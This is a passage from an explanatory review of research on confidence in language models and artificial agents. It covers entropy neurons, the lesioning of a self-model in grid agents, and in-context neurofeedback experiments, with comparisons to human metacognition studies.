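2. The stream gets longer, but no score has changed yet.
3. Before the model computes the scores, a step called layer normalisation subtracts the stream's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. A longer stream has a larger standard deviation.
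4. The larger divisor shrinks the part of the stream that does affect the scores. All the scores move closer together, and the probabilities become more even.

Suppose the part of the stream that affects the scores has a length of 10. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3, the total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20, and normalisation halves every score.

The model then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

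P(word i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, and T is the temperature, a setting that users can often adjust. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a temperature of 2 halves them. An active entropy neuron therefore works like a higher temperature, except that its strength varies from word to word depending on the text.

The table shows what happens to three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The last column assumes that the probabilities in the first row are accurate.

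| Scores | Probabilities | Entropy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Halved: 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.020 | 0.893 |
| 6% larger: 2.12, 1.06, 0 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.807 | 0.833 |

The order of the words is the same in every row because dividing numbers by the same positive number cannot change their ranking.

To check that the effect goes through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average, once while the divisor could change and once while they held it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

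### A model without layer normalisation

A more drastic test is to remove layer normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and briefly trained the models after each change to help them recover. They then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium by fixing them at their average activity.

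In the original model, this lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without layer normalisation, neither measure changed, although the same neurons were still there with much the same weights. A control model that had the same extra training but kept layer normalisation showed a weaker effect than the original. So the extra training weakened the neurons' effect somewhat, but only removing normalisation eliminated it.

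The small change in loss is poor evidence that the model's preferred words stayed the same. The last row of the table has almost the same combination of changes, with entropy falling by 3% and loss rising by 0.1%. When a model's probabilities are accurate, its loss is as low as it can be, and any small change to the probabilities will barely raise it, even a change that swaps the order of two nearly tied words. The mechanism itself is better evidence, and so is a direct check by Stolfo and colleagues. They ablated neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens and found that ablating some of them changed entropy noticeably but rarely changed the top-ranked word.

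Entropy neurons also explain only part of a model's certainty. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium lowered its average entropy by about 12%, much more than ablating the three neurons did. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they are trained from. The two kinds of model had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference. That conclusion goes too far, because the paper compared the neurons' weights but not their activity, and the same neurons could be more active in one model than in the other.

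### When the preferred word does change

The words are guaranteed to keep their order only if every score shrinks by exactly the same factor, which is only approximately true in real models. The directions that entropy neurons write to have very small but nonzero effects on the scores. In GPT-2, layer normalisation also adds a fixed vector after the division, which gives each word a bonus or penalty that does not shrink. Suppose one word gets a score of 3 from the stream and no bonus, while another gets 1 from the stream and a bonus of 1.8. The first word leads 3 to 2.8. If normalisation halves the stream's contribution, the second word leads 2.3 to 1.5.

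*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons sometimes changed a model's preferred word. The researchers gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The models always chose the most probable next word. Phi-1.5 normally completed this example with "English", but it chose "Japanese" after the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons.

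Ablating the neurons rarely switched a model's answer to the false statement. In Phi-1.5, it switched 0.4% of the answers that had originally come from stored knowledge, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had originally matched neither the false statement nor stored knowledge, the figures were 2.5% and 0.3%. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers in this second group switched. The constant bonus cannot explain the Llama result, because Llama models use a simpler normalisation without one. The neurons may have affected some scores directly.

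Unlike Stolfo's group, Tighidet and colleagues did not require the neurons they chose to have long output vectors, and the ones they chose in Llama-3-8B had shorter vectors than most. Some of those neurons may therefore work differently from the ones in GPT-2.

### Sampling and temperature

Even a uniform change in the scores preserves the model's answers only if the model always picks the top-ranked word. Chatbots often sample instead, choosing each word at random according to its probability. In the example above, halving the scores would lower the chance of producing the first word from 67% to 51%. If that word were the right answer, accuracy would fall by 16 percentage points even though the ranking had not changed. In a longer answer, one different word can also change the words that follow.

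In the trivia experiment described earlier, Cacioli tested the four models at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. Accuracy fell in all four as the temperature rose. Cacioli also measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduced the uncertainty about whether its answer was correct, as a fraction of that uncertainty. In three models this fraction stayed almost constant, varying by less than 0.03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. In the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, it varied by about 0.10.

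Here accuracy changed while the informativeness of confidence mostly did not, which is the reverse of the human experiments. This also means that temperature changes confidence without changing accuracy only if the model always takes its top choice.

### Is this like changing a person's confidence?

In some ways, entropy neurons separate confidence from accuracy more cleanly than any experiment on people. Cortese and colleagues could rule out only changes in accuracy of more than about four percentage points. In a language model, researchers can check every prediction to see whether ablating the neurons changes the preferred word. They also know how the neurons produce their effect, and can block it by holding the divisor constant.

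If a model chooses the highest of several scores and derives its certainty from the same scores, rescaling them will change its certainty but not its choice. This requires no separate estimate of whether the model is right, so it is only weak evidence of how the model is organised. The closest human parallel is the earlier example in which an intervention amplified signal and noise equally, and so changed only the evidence behind the choice.

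An entropy neuron likewise changes the first-order probabilities themselves, which determine what the model writes. If there were only two possible answers, rescaling the scores by the same factor on every question would leave the questions in the same order of confidence, like Ben's extra ten points, but the order can change when the vocabulary has thousands of words. Suppose a model gives its top word 55% in one sentence, where a single rival has 45%, and 60% in another, where 40 rivals have 1% each. Halving the scores reduces these top probabilities to 53% and 16%, so the model goes from being more certain in the second sentence to being far more certain in the first. Rescaling could therefore change metacognitive sensitivity as well as mean confidence, again without any monitoring process.

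Entropy also differs from confidence in an answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that its prediction is correct. A model can spread its probability over many phrasings of one opinion, or give the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time.

Because entropy neurons are in the last layer, they affect only the scores for the next word. When the model processes later words, it can use what entered the last layer at earlier positions, but not what the neurons there added. So if the model always takes its top choice and that choice stays the same, ablating entropy neurons while it answers cannot affect a confidence rating it gives afterwards. Ablating them during the rating would change how evenly probability is spread across the possible ratings,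 but would almost always leave the same rating on top. These neurons could also hardly have changed how often Gemma abstained, since it abstained only when that option ranked first. Kumaran and colleagues likewise regard them as adjusting the calibration of the output, not as computing the representation behind stated confidence.

### Hedging or self-evaluation?

Entropy neurons could still be the last step of a self-evaluation process if they became more active when the model was likely to be wrong. Stolfo and colleagues describe the strongest one in GPT-2 Small as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

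However, anything that evens out the probabilities, including a fixed temperature, produces this pattern. To test whether the neurons' timing matters, researchers could compare their real activity with a constant rescaling that produces the same average entropy. If the timing carries information about errors, the model's certainty should separate right predictions from wrong ones better with the real activity than with the constant rescaling. Baroni's group ran a similar test by fixing the neurons at their average activity, but this also lowered the average entropy, which alone could explain the small change in loss.

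The best evidence so far suggests that copying activates these neurons. Stolfo's group gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model became much more certain during the repeat, when it could copy. When the group stopped the strongest entropy neuron from exceeding its average activity from the first reading, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's certainty. When they disabled three heads (units of the attention mechanism) that specialise in copying, the neuron's activity returned almost to its earlier level.

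In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same connection when models answered questions about a document. In three models, ablating the copying heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect. The copying heads also tended to be more active when the document supported the answer. Entropy neurons can therefore make a model less certain of answers that are more likely to be right, the opposite of what an error detector should do.

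That doesn't entirely rule out self-evaluation. Copying makes a model extremely certain, so lowering its certainty somewhat may be useful even if the copied word is usually correct. A fairer test would compare predictions that would have been equally certain without the neurons' contribution. If the neurons were more active before wrong predictions, including in text that involves no copying, they would carry information about correctness that the other components had not already added to the scores.

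Researchers would also need to find where that information comes from. They could change an earlier signal that predicts correctness, hold the scores fixed up to the point where the entropy neurons act, and see whether the neurons' activity changes. If it did, the neurons would be passing on an evaluation computed earlier in the model.

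## Removing a self-monitoring module from an artificial agent

Nobody has yet shown that entropy neurons pass on a model's evaluation of its own answers. Another approach is to build an agent that certainly evaluates its own answers, then remove that ability. In December 2025, Phua did this with small neural networks that move around a simulated grid. After Phua disabled the module that monitored their internal state, the agents answered as accurately as before, but their confidence no longer depended on whether they were right.

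The result is unusually clear-cut because Phua designed the agents to make it possible. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether brains or language models have such a module, but researchers can use the agents to check their methods on a case where they already know the answer.

### Two routes out of the workspace

Phua set out to test theories of consciousness by building the mechanisms they describe. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Phua built the workspace as a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. Higher-order theories instead hold that consciousness requires the brain to represent its own states, so Phua added a self-model, a module that compresses 89 numbers about the agent's internal state into a summary. In the trained agents, this summary varied along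 only about two independent directions.

On each trial, an agent walks to a place where one of two cues briefly appears, partly obscured by noise. It then walks to one of two response zones to indicate which cue it saw. On half of the trials it also gives a confidence value, c, between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. With a lower value the agent opts out and scores nothing. If p is the chance of being right, a bet earns on average

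p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points, so betting is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5.

These points were not what taught the agents how confident to be. The agents learned to act by copying a program that knew the correct answers, and Phua trained the confidence output separately to minimise

−[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)]

where y is 1 if the agent's own intended answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average this is lowest when c equals the agent's chance of being right. Phua chose this target so that the self-model would learn about the agent's own mistakes instead of learning to predict the program.

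Information leaves the workspace by two routes:

- workspace → actions
- workspace → self-model → confidence

The actions bypass the self-model, and the confidence output has no other source of information.

### Testing the agents without the self-model

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each one twice, first intact and then with the self-model's summary replaced by zeros, without retraining in between.

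| | With the self-model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 ROC area | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when the agent was more likely to be right | About 0.54 on every trial |

The ROC area fell by 0.42 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.45) and was exactly 0.50 in every agent without the self-model. Like Cleo's ratings in the earlier example, these agents' confidence ratings carried no information about their accuracy. This is an extreme form of the loss of metacognitive sensitivity that Rounis and colleagues reported after theta-burst stimulation.

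Unlike Cleo's, their mean confidence probably changed too. If the training worked as intended, the intact agents' confidence should have averaged close to their accuracy of 88%, so a constant 0.54 would be a large drop. But the value 0.54 has no particular meaning. If the confidence output is a single layer, it computes

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

where z is the self-model's summary and w and b are fixed after training. Setting z to zero leaves only b, and a b of 0.16 gives 0.54.

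Without its self-model, the agent would have a confidence of 0.54, which is above 0.5, so it would bet on every trial and earn about 0.76 points per trial. With the same accuracy and perfect insight, it would earn 0.88. If b had been −0.16, confidence would have been 0.46, and the agent would never have bet. Its insight would be zero with either value of b, so neither its earnings nor its willingness to bet is a good measure of insight. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* raises a similar problem with people, because changing only the size of the bet can change how often they bet high, and so how aware they seem.

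Phua also replaced the summary with noise or shuffled its contents, and the ROC area again fell to about 0.50. The confidence output therefore needs the right information from the self-model, rather than just any activity. Shuffling may also be the better comparison with Cleo, because if each trial receives the summary from another trial, the ratings keep their average and spread but lose their connection to accuracy.

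In another control, Phua left the self-model intact but disabled the workspace, to test whether a self-model with no workspace to monitor would produce unwarranted confidence. The ROC area was 0.49, compared with 0.86 for intact agents. This analysis assigned 0.50 to the few agents that made no errors. Agents opted out of 14% of trials, up from 4%. Phua concludes that confidence became uninformative instead of uniformly high. But the agents still bet on 86% of trials, which is too many if their accuracy had fallen to chance. Because the agents' actions also depend on the workspace, disabling it should damage both accuracy and confidence.

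### What the wiring guaranteed

The self-model did not influence the agent's actions, so removing it could not make the answers worse. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is presumably chance variation between test runs. The ROC area also had to be 0.50 after the removal, because an output whose input never varies is constant, and a constant cannot separate correct answers from errors. Only the ROC area of 0.92 with the self-model in place was not guaranteed, because the self-model might have failed to learn anything useful. This happened in one of the 20 agents, where the ROC area was about 0.5 even before the removal.

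In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built networks in which a second network bets on whether the first network's answers are correct. They could have simulated blindsight by cutting the connections between the two, but they added noise to the input instead because cutting the connections "would obviously result in a dissociation".

Phua defends such simulations by arguing that a proposed mechanism is probably wrong if it fails to produce the predicted effects even in a simple system. That argument is reasonable when the simulation could fail, but here the lesion would have spared accuracy whether or not higher-order theories are true. Phua also built a version of the agent that did use the self-model to choose its actions, and removing the self-model from that version could have damaged accuracy as well.

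Removing the self-model changed metacognitive sensitivity but not accuracy, and no intervention did the reverse. This is a single dissociation, although Phua calls it a double one.

Much of the information about correctness was available without the self-model. Phua compared the self-model with principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. The self-model predicted correctness better, but only by about five percentage points of ROC area. The lesion cut the only route by which this information could reach the confidence output, so its effect does not show that the information exists only in the self-model.

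*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a network that learned both to answer and to predict whether its answers were right. Both outputs read from the same final layer, and two directions explained more than 97% of the variation in that layer. One direction predicted the choice, and the other predicted confidence and was close to the absolute value of the first. This matches signal detection theory, in which a single stream of evidence determines both choice and confidence. A simulated lesion to the layer caused no selective loss of confidence. Training a network to predict its own correctness is therefore not enough to produce a separate confidence process.

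### Learning confidence without labels

Phua told the agents during training whether each intended answer was right, and considers it an open question whether they could have learned informative confidence from reward alone. Phua also notes that the tasks were simple grids with a few possible actions, and that 20 training runs can reveal only large effects.

A module labeled "confidence" can easily end up carrying no information. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave agents three self-monitoring modules and trained them to find food and avoid predators. The module that produced confidence learned to predict the agent's next internal state, but nothing trained its confidence value to match the agent's success. Across 20 training runs, this value became almost constant (standard deviation below 0.006). Changing the modules' outputs barely affected the agents'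 actions. Removing such a module would leave performance intact, but the result would not be evidence about confidence.

Xie then made the agents' decisions depend on the modules, for example by having low confidence increase exploration. These agents did somewhat better than those with ignored modules (P = 0.06), but not significantly better than agents with no self-monitoring (P = 0.67). Xie recommends having agents use self-monitoring to make decisions. In the betting task, Phua instead kept the self-model separate from the choice of answer. Removing it therefore could not directly change the answers, but the self-model also could not help the agent choose them. A brain or language model that uses confidence to guide its choices may not contain a module that researchers could remove without also affecting those choices.

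Other work suggests that training by reward can produce something like confidence. Researchers used reward to train one version of the network with the shared final layer to judge the tilt of a striped patch or opt out for a smaller, guaranteed reward. Its opt-out decisions showed a bias also found in animals, but its choices and confidence still shared one decision variable. The agents in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning (2026)* have no way to report confidence, but researchers derived a confidence-like signal from the agents' internal activity, and it followed patterns seen in human confidence ratings. Neither result shows that reward produces a separate module.

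### Is it synthetic blindsight?

Phua describes the agents without a self-model as a synthetic analogue of blindsight, because they discriminate well but their confidence does not track whether they are right. This behaviour resembles blindsight, but the details differ.

The best comparison is an experiment with GY, a blindsight patient. As Thorat and Chopra (2026) describe in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, the experimenters used much fainter stimuli in GY's normal field than in his blind field, so he was about equally accurate in both. He could bet on his answer or on a coin flip. The ROC areas below are calculated from his accuracy, his betting rate and the correlation between the two.

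| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Bets on his own answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Approximate type-2 ROC area | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Trials on which he reported seeing the stimulus | 43% | 3% |

GY's bets were less informative in the blind field but still carried a good deal of information, while the agents' confidence carried none. GY also bet about equally often in both fields, whereas the agents' mean confidence probably fell. Thorat and Chopra caution that the evidence linking awareness to better metacognition at equal accuracy rests mainly on this one experiment.

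The damage is also in a different place, since GY's injury is to the primary visual cortex, which supplies the evidence, while Phua removed the monitor. Damage to the input seems closer to the human case, and in the shared-layer network it was enough to produce a similar pattern. The noisy input that Pasquali and colleagues used had a milder effect. Their networks' accuracy hardly changed (80% without noise and 78.5% with it), but the networks bet high on 37% of correct answers instead of 63%, and on 9% of errors instead of 23%. The ROC area calculated from these figures is 0.70 without noise and 0.64 with it, so the noise mostly made the networks bet high less often, whether they were right or wrong. Pasquali and colleagues describe the bets with noise as no better than chance because only 48.5% of them were advantageous, meaning high on a correct answer or low on an error. But that measure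 also falls when a mostly accurate network bets high less often.

Phua's agents had no way to report whether they saw the cue, so the last row of the table has no counterpart in them. Phua says the agents are not conscious, and treats their success on such tests as a warning that a system can pass them without feeling anything. "Loss of metacognitive sensitivity" would describe the result without suggesting that an experience is missing.

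### A positive control

Phua's agents were designed with a separate self-monitoring module, so they could serve as a positive control for methods that look for separate confidence processes in language models. In laboratory work, a positive control is a sample known to contain what a test is supposed to detect, so a negative result means something is wrong with the test.

Researchers could build steering vectors for confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Gemma. Adding a vector to the self-model's summary can change only the agent's confidence, while adding one built the same way to the workspace could also change its answers. Researchers who did not know the agent's wiring should be able to tell from the results which of the two places had been steered. If their method failed in a network this small, they would have little reason to trust it in Gemma. Because steering the self-model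 cannot change accuracy, they could also use it to measure how often their accuracy test falsely detects a change.

Researchers would also need a negative control, and the network with a shared decision variable is a good candidate. Lesioning its final layer of features caused no selective loss of confidence, but adding random noise to the same layer lowered meta-d′ more than d′. A researcher who tried only noise might have wrongly concluded that the network has a separate confidence process.

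AI researchers test interpretability methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. *How to train your model organism (2026)* proposes that a good one should show the intended behaviour reliably, remain as capable as the model it came from, and have natural-looking outputs and internal activity. Phua's agents meet the first condition, but they have no language abilities to preserve, and their confidence information is in a labelled module instead of being mixed into a residual stream. *Mechanistic Tomography (2026)* similarly warns that its own tests on planted mechanisms assume only a few interactions matter, which may not be true of natural mechanisms.

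A harder control would be a language model with a separate confidence module that writes its output back into the residual stream. Researchers could hide the module's location and test whether a method can find it. They would need several versions of the model, trained in different ways, because *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* reports that training strongly affects how easy a model organism is to interpret.

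## Neurofeedback given to language models

Phua built agents with a labelled module for self-monitoring. Ordinary language models have no such module, but they might still be able to monitor some of their own activity and change it on request. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* by adapting neurofeedback to models. They turned a model's activations into a score, showed the model examples of the scores, and told it to produce a particular score. The models appeared to succeed, but later experiments suggest that most of the effect came from the text the models wrote. None of these experiments has targeted confidence.

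### Labels computed from activations

The researchers used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream over the sentence's tokens at one layer to get a vector h, and measured how far it lay along a chosen direction w:

a = w · h

The label was 1 if a was above the median and 0 otherwise. The prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences and described each label as a score of "the activation of your brain". It did not explain what the direction represented.

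In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence that would receive a given label. In the implicit control task, the experimenters supplied the sentence, so the model could succeed only by processing the same words differently.

One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, numbered from the one that captures the most variation in the activations to the one that captures the least. Llama-3.1-8B reported labels most accurately for the moral direction, then for the early components, but it did much worse than a classifier that read the activations directly. The moral direction was also the easiest to control, and early components were easier to control than late ones. Prompts aimed at late components moved other directions more, on average, than the intended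 one.

Implicit control followed a similar pattern, but its effects were much smaller and were close to zero in early layers. Much of a model's success in the explicit task therefore came from the words it chose.

### Success without access to activations

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could do all this without any access to its activations. If sentences about helping strangers are labeled 1 and sentences about cheating are labeled 0, the model only has to continue the pattern, which a person reading the same prompt could also do.

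They argue that a proper test requires privileged access. The model must in principle be able to get the scored quantity from its internal states, and an outsider who sees only the model's input and output must not be able to work it out.

The implicit task seems to meet this requirement because the model cannot choose the words. Aoki and colleagues reply that the model may still plan a suitably moral sentence of its own, and that traces of this plan could remain in its activations when the experimenters substitute another sentence. This would be a form of self-regulation, because the activations would change while the text stayed the same. But the model would have learned from the examples what to aim for, without detecting anything about its own activity.

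Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the labels can be predicted from the text alone. They trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the model has processed them in context. These classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the models did. The researchers also shuffled the moral labels before fitting the moral direction, which made the direction arbitrary. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label.

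The classifiers show that a model could succeed using only the text. The results with shuffled labels are weaker evidence about what the models actually did. An arbitrary direction may also capture little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models have difficulty reporting such directions.

### Fifty scores for the same sentence

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the task to resemble DecNef more closely. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without saying how they calculated it. After each repetition, a probe converted the model's average activity on the sentence into a probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone. The next message gave the score, and the cycle ran for 50 turns.

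In one condition the score was 100p, rounded down. In another it was 100 minus that number, and in a third it was random. If the model could regulate the activity behind the score, p should be higher in the first condition than in the second. The researchers also asked the model to classify the sentence itself, in a side question that did not become part of the conversation.

They tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five layers each, with about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. At the middle layer, the average probe output for sentiment rose in all three conditions, even with random scores, so a rise alone is not evidence of control. The next table counts the tests in which the first condition ended significantly higher than the second.

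| What the probe detected | Probe output, of 20 tests | Model's own classification, of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 | 12 |
| Morality | 6 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | 2 |

Of these 45 significant results, 19 came from Qwen3-8B and only six from the larger Qwen3-32B. Every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. When the researchers told the models that a probe was scoring their activations, the number of significant results fell to 38.

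The results were also inconsistent in direction, which is easy to miss because the tests were one-sided. In at least 11 of the 60 tests of probe output, the P value was 0.996 or higher, so the output had moved clearly in the wrong direction. The scores did affect the models' activity, but often not in the way that would have earned a higher score.

Even the successes might not involve self-regulation. If the probe rates a sentence as 70% positive, the model is shown a score of about 70 in one condition and 30 in the other. The higher score might make the model's activity more positive simply because it is good news, as other cheerful text might. If the probe rated most sentences as positive, this effect would produce a difference in the rewarded direction. It would also help explain why sentiment gave the most significant results.

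### An outside writer

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing the same kind of score in every conversation and telling the model either to maximise or to minimise it. They then subtracted the results from matching conversations in which the scores were random. Most of the 42 scores they used were based on directions or patterns with no obvious meaning.

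They first let the models write freely, but added a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked, in which one model wrote the sentences and the score came from the activations of another model that read them. If access to its own activations helped a model, it should have moved its own score more than another equally skilled model could.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on average and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model had a significant advantage with its own scores. The other three models hardly moved their own scores, and two of them, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, did not move any other model's scores either. The successful models had probably learned from the conversation which sentences scored well, as Aoki and colleagues suspected.

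The researchers then kept the sentence the same and tested ten models for 30 turns. The gap between maximising and minimising the score reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. It stayed within 0.2 points of zero in the other seven models. On this scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences, so if the scores follow a bell curve, 1.8 points is only about 0.08 standard deviations. This is the best evidence so far that some models can regulate their activity from a score alone, but the effect is tiny.

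### Reporting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used neurofeedback labels to test monitoring without control. They gave models questions that came with a false claim. For example, they stated that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asked who made it. While the model reasoned towards an answer, they copied its activity into a neutral prompt and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. The more often a name appeared, the more dominant they considered the corresponding belief.

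They sorted dominance into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of just two names, the subject and the false answer. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of the models on factual questions.

| Belief being rated | Model's own report | Classifier given two names |
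|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Random guessing would give 33%. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% to 43%, and Llama did no better than chance. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers learned from many more examples than the 30 in the models' prompts, but it shows that the two names contain enough information for a classifier to match the models' accuracy.

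Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the model's activity without changing the text. They injected activity representing the false answer into the question, and Gemma's "high" ratings for that belief rose from 17% to 47%. They argue that a model relying only on patterns in the text would not have changed its ratings. But the injection could have had the same effect as making the word "Fiat" more prominent in the question. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that bases its rating on the two names would respond to this too.

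There is also a mismatch in timing, because the labels came from an earlier run in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. In the reporting task, the model gave a label instead of reasoning, so it was predicting how it would process the question rather than observing itself do so.

### How close is this to the human experiment?

The next table compares the confidence experiment by Cortese and colleagues with the two main experiments on control in models.

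| | Cortese and colleagues | Ji-An and colleagues | Aoki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Confidence | Morality and principal components | Sentiment, morality, truthfulness |
| Reward | Money, in proportion to the disc | None, only a label to imitate | None beyond the score itself |
| Feedback on the learner's own attempts | About 160 times a day | None | 50 times in a row |
| Held fixed | Type of stimulus (moving dots) | Sentence, in the implicit task only | Sentence |
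| Duration of the change | Mostly kept for a week | One conversation | One conversation |
| Test of behaviour | Dot task, before and after training | None | Classification of the sentence after each score |

The experiment by Ji-An and colleagues is only loosely "neurofeedback", because the model made a single attempt and was never given its score. Aoki and colleagues scored each attempt, but their experiment still differs from DecNef in how learning could occur.

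A person's brain activity varies from trial to trial even when the screen looks the same, so reward can strengthen a useful pattern when it happens to appear. With fixed text and no random sampling, a language model's activity can change only because the conversation has become longer and contains new scores, so the model has little variation to learn from. The models in these experiments also kept the same weights throughout, so they had no way to retain what they learned once the conversation ended.

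This also affects the test of behaviour. The people in the human experiment judged the dots with no disc on the screen, whereas the model classified its sentence with all the earlier scores still in the prompt. A long run of high scores might make it answer "positive" regardless of any change in its activity on the sentence. Ji-An and colleagues note that neurofeedback could also work by updating a model's weights. A researcher could then test the model in a new conversation without scores, which would match DecNef more closely.

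### Confidence as a target

No published neurofeedback experiment on a language model appears to have targeted confidence. Ji-An and colleagues list confidence judgements as a task for future work. The closest target so far is belief dominance, because it correlated with the score the model gave to each candidate answer (on factual questions, r = 0.73 for the true answer in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma). But belief dominance measures how strongly an answer is present in the model's activity, not the model's confidence that its own answer is correct.

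Confidence would also be hard to keep privileged, because an outside observer could partly predict it from the difficulty of the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a model's activity on a question whether it would answer correctly. In most comparisons, probes that read a different model's activity did about as well, partly because the models were right and wrong on many of the same questions. On questions where two models differed, probes that read the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Researchers who used confidence as the score would therefore have to hold the question and answer constant, or the model could do well just by judging the question's difficulty.

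### What the method is still useful for

Cortese and colleagues could not directly create a chosen activity pattern in someone's cortex, so they rewarded people for producing it. An experimenter can change a model's confidence by adding a vector to its activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Neurofeedback would change the model's confidence much less, and through an unknown mechanism.

According to Ji-An and colleagues, one advantage of the indirect method is that a model changing its own activity should keep its activations within their natural range, whereas steering can push them outside it. But in their explicit control task, Llama-3.1-70B's activations sometimes moved further along the moral direction than they ever did without the instruction.

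Neurofeedback is more useful for finding out whether a model can regulate itself, which steering cannot show because the experimenter does all the regulating. Some models can regulate themselves when they know the target. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models wrote a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word. The researchers also tried other prompts, including offers of reward or punishment. The word was more strongly represented in the models' activity when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to. The main difficulty in the fixed-sentence experiments may therefore be working out from a number which state to change.

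Even a large effect with a fixed sentence would not prove that a model monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for this but not sufficient. A model also uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, but people don't call that introspection. Similarly, a displayed score might change a model's activity without the model representing that activity. To test this, Baldelli and colleagues suggest using causal interventions to trace how the scores in the text affect the model's activity on the sentence.

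## What a selective intervention on a model would have to show

None of the neurofeedback experiments on language models targeted confidence, so the closest comparisons with the human experiments are steering, ablation and the removal of an agent's self-model, which Phua describes in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025). The table lists them next to the experiments on people.

| Intervention | Timing | What moved | Could accuracy have changed? |
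|---|---|---|---|
| Cortese and colleagues: neurofeedback, frontal and parietal areas | Before the choice | Mean confidence up and, less certainly, down; sensitivity fell after upward training | Yes, by about 4 points undetected |
| Rounis and colleagues: theta-burst pulses, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Before | Sensitivity down, but not reliably in later experiments | Yes, but a staircase held it near 75% |
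| Shekhar and Rahnev: three pulses, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Before | Mean confidence down | Yes, by about 2 points undetected |
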